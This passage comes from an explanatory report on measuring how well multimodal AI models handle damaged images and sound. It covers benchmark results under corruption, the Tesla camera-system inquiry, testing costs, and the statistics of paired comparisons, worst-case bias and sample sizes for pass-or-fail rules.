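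The effect is much weaker in the strongest of the three models. Across five kinds of damage and seven scores, Qwen2.5-VL-3B never beat its score on clean images and matched it only once. It scored 61.6 on MathVista, whereas the apparent gains occurred in models that could answer few of the questions to begin with. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, all three models did worse under every kind of damage. Qwen's score fell from 77.9 to 54.2 when the image was out of focus.

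A score that rises when images are damaged is a bad basis for predicting how a model will handle real photographs. As with Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the model may hardly use the picture, or the gain may be due to chance, so the gain doesn't show that poor photographs are harmless for reasoning tasks.

### Pictures that people can't read either

Damage can also remove the information needed for an answer. A model that fails on such a picture isn't necessarily weak, and training can't fix the failure. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* treats people's score of about 80 percent on its damaged items as a loss of about 20 percent, and predicts a similar loss for models. But that assumes people would have answered every question correctly without the damage. Some of the questions are deliberately tricky, so the loss caused by missing information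 is probably smaller.

A fairer estimate subtracts people's drop from the model's drop on the same items:

$$(\mathrm{Acc}^{\text{model}}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{model}}_{\text{damaged}}) - (\mathrm{Acc}^{\text{people}}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{people}}_{\text{damaged}})$$

Of the 11.0 points that models lost under the worst visual corruption in SCEval, 8.8 were due to the models' own weakness. Unlike SCEval, R-Bench removes information on purpose, since its highest level of damage is strong enough to mislead people.

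Test items too damaged to read usually have little effect on how models rank, since every model fails on them or guesses. But they matter a great deal when a model must reach a minimum accuracy, because a requirement of 85 percent may be impossible to meet honestly if people can answer only 80 percent of the damaged items.

Removing unreadable images makes a test fairer to the model but less like real use, where customers do send them. A deployer should keep them in its own test and count "I can't read this" as the right answer. Otherwise the test rewards guessing, which could be dangerous if the picture shows a medicine label.

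### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator's inquiry into Tesla's self-driving software shows what can be at stake. It covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one fatal and another that caused an injury. According to 快科技, the inquiry was at the engineering analysis stage in July 2026, the last stage before the regulator closes a case or seeks a recall. The regulator had given Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests for information.

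In one request, the regulator asks for messages, test records and data related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", because the document may show that Tesla knew of weaknesses in its camera-only system. Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Besides the model and the sensors, the inquiry covers a 2024 change that turned a warning about degraded operation from red to yellow and removed its sound.

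A good score on ImageNet-C would have been weak evidence that a system could handle these conditions. The benchmark has no sun glare or airborne dust, and in tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, performance in its artificial fog only weakly predicted performance in real fog. Mintun and colleagues suggested in 2021 that glare might cause a driving system with good benchmark results to fail. The nine crashes don't show how often the software fails in glare, though, because that would require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions without crashing.

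Taori and colleagues mention an earlier case from medicine, an attempt to put into use a neural network that detects diabetes from pictures of the retina. They quote the lesson that "an accuracy assessment from a lab goes only so far".

### Ranking the same models on artificial and logged damage

A direct test would start with logged inputs from a system in use. People would label the correct answers and sort the inputs by fault, including those with several faults. Researchers would then artificially damage copies of the clean inputs from the same log, matching the real faults and their strength as closely as possible. They would score each candidate model separately on the clean inputs, the artificially damaged copies and the inputs damaged in real use.

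The artificial test would be worth running if it were better than clean accuracy at predicting how models rank on inputs damaged in real use. As in the study proposed for clean accuracy, researchers would have to allow for chance, here by randomly splitting the inputs damaged in real use into two halves and checking how well the ranking on one half predicts the ranking on the other. They should also report how much accuracy on these inputs a buyer would lose by choosing the model that scored best on the artificial test.

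It would help to test two sets of artificial damage, a standard one such as ImageNet-C's and one tailored to the intended use, perhaps with a tool like DeepBench. If only the tailored set predicted how models rank in real use, a developer's general profile would be of limited value, and deployers would have to specify the damage themselves.

A small first version could draw mostly on Du and colleagues' data, which include 100 pages in clean, simulated and photographed form. Scoring models separately on the simulated and real photographs of those pages would show whether the same models do best on both. Sound needs its own comparison with real recordings, because similar results on simulated and real photographs can't show that added hospital noise predicts errors in a noisy clinic.

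## Who can run the tests, at what cost and how precisely

Only the deployer has a log of the inputs its cameras and customers produce, so nobody else can test models on those inputs without its help. Some people therefore argue that robustness testing should be left to deployers. Others reply that developers should be required to do it, because most deployers lack the access, labelled data and money to do it well.

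### What each side knows

The developer knows which images the model saw in training, how its software resizes a picture and when one version replaces another. It can also correct a weakness by retraining the model. But it doesn't know how many of a customer's photographs are dark, or how much it harms the customer when the model misreads one.

A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers controls the model version and every image-resizing step. A deployer that rents a remote service may control neither. The provider could change the resizing the week after the test, and the deployer would see only that the answers had changed.

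Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for an auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, and outside-the-box access covers documents, data and the developer's own test results. An auditor with black-box access can measure a model's accuracy on blurred images but can't check whether the developer trained the model on the same blur.

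Repeating a test won't always reveal a change of version either. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model again, or with different hardware or software settings, and between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong or back. A deployer that retests every month should expect some such changes even when the model is the same.

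Deployers can also make mistakes in scoring. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, a change that few kinds of damage match in size.

### Public testing tools

Shared software can prevent some of these mistakes. AI Verify, a toolkit supported by Singapore's government, tests the robustness, fairness and explainability of "traditional" AI systems, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*. These are mostly models that sort or score tables and images, as the foundation explains in its introduction to the code.

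The AI Verify toolkit has packages that damage images at several severities. One adds three kinds of noise, *aiverify-digital-corruptions* changes brightness, contrast, compression, tilt and saturation, and *aiverify-environment-corruptions* adds rain, fog and snow. These packages cover much of what ImageNet-C covers. They do not cover sound, typing errors or open-ended questions about a picture. A deployer could still use them to damage its own photographs and write a script that sends the results to a multimodal model.

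Singapore also has Project Moonshot, a toolkit for developers of AI apps. According to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, it provides the tools for a starter kit for safety-testing applications built on language models. Testing applications suits deployers, but they would have to check whether the tests include damaged inputs.

An outside tester also needs advice on which kinds of damage make sense to test. AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* describes a test of a model that recognises activities from the positions of a person's joints. The testers met the team behind the model to choose suitable changes. One was mirroring, which leaves the right answer the same because a mirrored runner is still running.

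### What the tests cost

VLM-RobustBench requires about 189,000 answers per model, from 135 runs on each of two question sets. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of the questions to keep this manageable, and the full sets would have required about 943,000 answers. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, testing each model costs about $1,900 instead of $9,400.

The MLLM-IC benchmark has a small version with 8.4 percent of the items. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* reports that, on eight consumer graphics cards, this version cut testing time from 75 hours to 6.3 for DeepSeek-VL and from 60.7 hours to 5.1 for LLaVA-1.5. The overall pattern of results stayed the same. A small company could afford to run the small version, but it has only 50 questions for each ability, too few to compare two models on a single ability.

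People's time can cost more than computing. The annotators for SCEval checked 19,944 damaged pictures and recordings. If each check took 15 seconds, the work would take about 83 hours.

Kübler and colleagues found a way to test models with fewer questions. They had a model answer the 12,032 questions of a text benchmark ten times with some randomness, then removed those on which its result never changed. This shrank the set by almost half but kept 86 to 89 percent of the questions on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. The smaller set works for detecting a loss of accuracy but not for measuring accuracy itself, because the remaining questions are no longer typical. Blur may also affect some of the removed questions.

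### The standard error of a score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that users might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Some models answer 35 percent of 532 MMMU-Pro questions correctly. That score has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a model's true accuracy could easily be 4 points higher or lower. Saxena and colleagues count mild damage as harmless if it lowers accuracy by at most one point, about half that standard error.

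The true number of questions was probably smaller than 532. Clean scores of 31.5 and 40.7 percent are impossible with 532 questions, while the scores of all nine models in the main comparison match a whole number of correct answers out of 324. With 324 questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points. The calculations below use 532, so they probably overstate the precision somewhat.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. In Miller's example, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one the simple formula gives. Several questions about one photograph, or many frames from one drive, cause the same problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are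 40 to 60 percent too small.

### Comparing results question by question

The drop from a model's clean score to its damaged score is more precise than the two separate scores because both runs use the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams, where a ten-point gap between two candidates means more if both took the same exam.

Let $b$ be the number of questions that go from right to wrong when the picture is damaged, and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. The measured drop is $(b-c)/n$, and all the other questions cancel out. If $p$ is the share of results that change, and the damage does no harm on balance, the standard error of the drop is

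$$\mathrm{SE}_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

With 532 questions and 10 percent of results changing, this is 1.4 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.9.

Suppose that blur turns 30 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, a drop of 2.3 points. If the blur were harmless, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. At least 30 heads in 48 tosses happens about 6 percent of the time, so this drop could still be chance. Kübler and colleagues recommend this test, a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test, and supply a script for it. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library for error bars and model comparisons.

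Even with paired comparisons, the one-point threshold is too small to classify corruptions reliably. On MMMU-Pro, mild damage changed 3.9 percent of results on average, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points. If all 42 mild corruptions were harmless, about five would still exceed the threshold by chance. A corruption with a true drop of two points would count as harmless about one time in eight.

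Two different models disagree on more questions than one model does with itself. As a rule of thumb, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about as large as that of one model's score. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which Kang and colleagues tested on 273 questions, that standard error is 2.6 points on clean inputs. Gemini's 4.8-point lead on clean inputs could therefore be anywhere from about zero to about ten points. If the true lead were 2 points, Qwen would become the better choice once 21 percent, rather than 38 percent, of inputs were very noisy. Qwen's 7.6-point lead under noise is clearer, though it stands out partly because it is one of the most extreme results in a large table.

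If a model's answers vary at random, a deployer with few labelled photographs can gain some precision by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, asking twice reduces the variance by a third and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. Wang found that random variation in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Repetition doesn't make up for photographs that don't represent the real inputs.

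Every drop in a robustness profile also depends on the same clean run, so an unusually high or low score on that run shifts them all. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran the unmodified language model twice and compared every altered version with the average. With a single run, the correlation between the altered versions' scores on the same prompt was 0.49, and the second run reduced it to 0.12. A second run helps only if the model's answers vary from run to run; otherwise, a tester would need more clean questions.

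### Why the largest drop overstates the worst case

The worst-case drop in VLM-RobustBench is the largest of 133 measured drops. Each contains some chance error, and choosing the largest favours conditions in which the error made the drop look bigger. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c,s} \hat{\Delta}_{c,s}\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{c,s} \Delta_{c,s}$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the measured drop and $\Delta$ the true one. Take a model that no damage affects at all. With a standard error of 0.9 points and independent errors, the largest of its 133 measured drops would average about 2.2 points. The shared clean run makes the errors partly move together, which reduces this figure but doesn't remove the bias.

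The upward bias in the worst-case figure is small when one condition is far worse than the rest. Molmo2-8B lost 33.9 points on MMBench under strong upsampling and 25.6 under the next worst corruption, so chance hardly affected which one ranked worst. On MMMU-Pro the largest drops are close together, so the worst-case figure is more likely to be too high. Gemma, for example, lost 9.9 points there under strong upsampling and the same under strong zoom blur.

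Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same bias in measures of how unequally a model treats different groups of people. They also warn against the usual way of calculating a confidence interval for these measures, resampling the data many times, because it adds noise and so inflates the largest value in each new sample even more.

A simple remedy is to split the questions in half, using one half to find the worst condition and the other to measure its drop. Kübler and colleagues instead simulate how large the biggest of several drops would be by chance. They designed this method for benchmarks that each have their own questions, so a tester who damages the same pictures in many ways would have to adapt it.

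### A pass-or-fail test

If a regulator passed every model that showed no significant drop, it would reward small tests, since 50 questions will rarely reveal a drop of 3 points. Kaplan notes that "not significantly different from zero" is not "equivalent". The regulator could instead require a non-inferiority test, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) defines for comparing two models. The tester fixes a margin $m$ in advance, and the model passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than $m$.

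Two more choices determine the number of questions. One is how often a model with a drop of exactly $m$ may pass by luck, usually 5 percent. The other is how often a model with no drop should pass, known as the test's power and usually 80 percent. The number of questions per condition is then

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

With 10 percent of results changing and a margin of 3 points, $n = 6.18 \times 0.10 / 0.03^2 \approx 690$. A one-point margin takes nine times as many, about 6,200. The share of changed results matters too:

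| Results that change | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (mild damage on MMMU-Pro) | 270 | 620 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 690 | 1,500 | 6,200 |
| 17% (Bench-C) | 1,200 | 2,600 | 10,500 |

Singh uses this formula to plan tests of whether a compressed language model is equivalent to the original, meaning neither worse nor better by more than the margin. The formula gives too few questions for that two-sided claim. At that number, a compressed model that performs the same as the original would pass both halves of the test only 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent power takes about 39 percent more questions. The formula is correct for a release rule that limits only losses.

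These numbers assume that the true drop is zero. If the true drop is 1 point and the margin is 3, the model is only 2 points from failing, and the test needs about 1,500 questions instead of 690. If the true drop is 2 points, the test needs about 6,200. A rule with a three-point margin and a small test would stop many models whose true drop is within the margin.

A long list of conditions makes passing harder still. If the results were independent, a model with an 80 percent chance of passing each of 15 conditions would have only a 4 percent chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 1,600 questions per condition at the three-point margin. Using the same photographs for every condition makes the results less independent, so fewer questions are needed, but a regulator still has good reason to keep the list short.

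### What this means for floors

A floor compares accuracy with a fixed number, so pairing doesn't help. If a model passes whenever its measured score is above 75, one whose true accuracy is exactly 75 will pass about half the time. A stricter rule requires the test to show that accuracy is above 75, with a 5 percent risk of error. To pass it 80 percent of the time, a model needs roughly this many questions:

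| True accuracy | Questions per condition |
|---|---|
| 76% | 11,500 |
| 78% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 440 |
| 85% | 100 |

The closer a model's accuracy is to the required minimum, the larger and more expensive the test needed to show that it passes. The hypothetical model B, which scores 78 percent under blur, would need a test of 1,250 blurred photographs. A law that sets a minimum accuracy should also specify the number of questions or the allowed error. Otherwise two companies with equally good products could get opposite results because one ran a smaller test.

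### What a small deployer can do

To test with artificial damage, the deployer needs only one set of labelled photographs, because a program can damage each one in many ways. For 690 photographs and 15 corruptions, a model gives about 11,000 answers, which would cost $110 at one cent each. Labelling the photographs takes 11.5 hours at a minute each. The one-point margin requires more photographs, and labelling alone takes about 100 hours.

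Testing on real damage takes far more work, because a naturally blurred photograph has no clean version to compare it with. At an accuracy of 80 percent and a margin of 3 points, the deployer would need about 2,200 clean and 2,200 blurred photographs. If one in 20 logged inputs is blurred, the deployer would have to sort through about 44,000 to find enough blurred ones.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) proposes a test that needs no labels from the deployer. It estimates the probability that each answer is correct, then checks whether the average estimate is lower on the deployer's inputs than on the developer's test data by more than a set margin. The test therefore depends on accurate estimates. If damage makes a model confident in wrong answers, the estimates could be too high, and the test would miss these failures, which the deployer most needs to find.

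Most small deployers will only be able to find large failures. With 100 labelled photographs and 10 percent of results changing, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of about 8 points. That is enough to discover that the deployer's own software enlarges images in a harmful way, or that a model fails on grainy pictures. It isn't enough to choose between two models that are 2 points apart, so the deployer can reasonably take the cheaper one.

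The larger tests are more practical for developers, who can spread the cost over all their customers. The results would be more useful to deployers if developers published them question by question, because two averages are not enough for a paired comparison. Question-by-question results are rare even where they would be easy to publish. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim.
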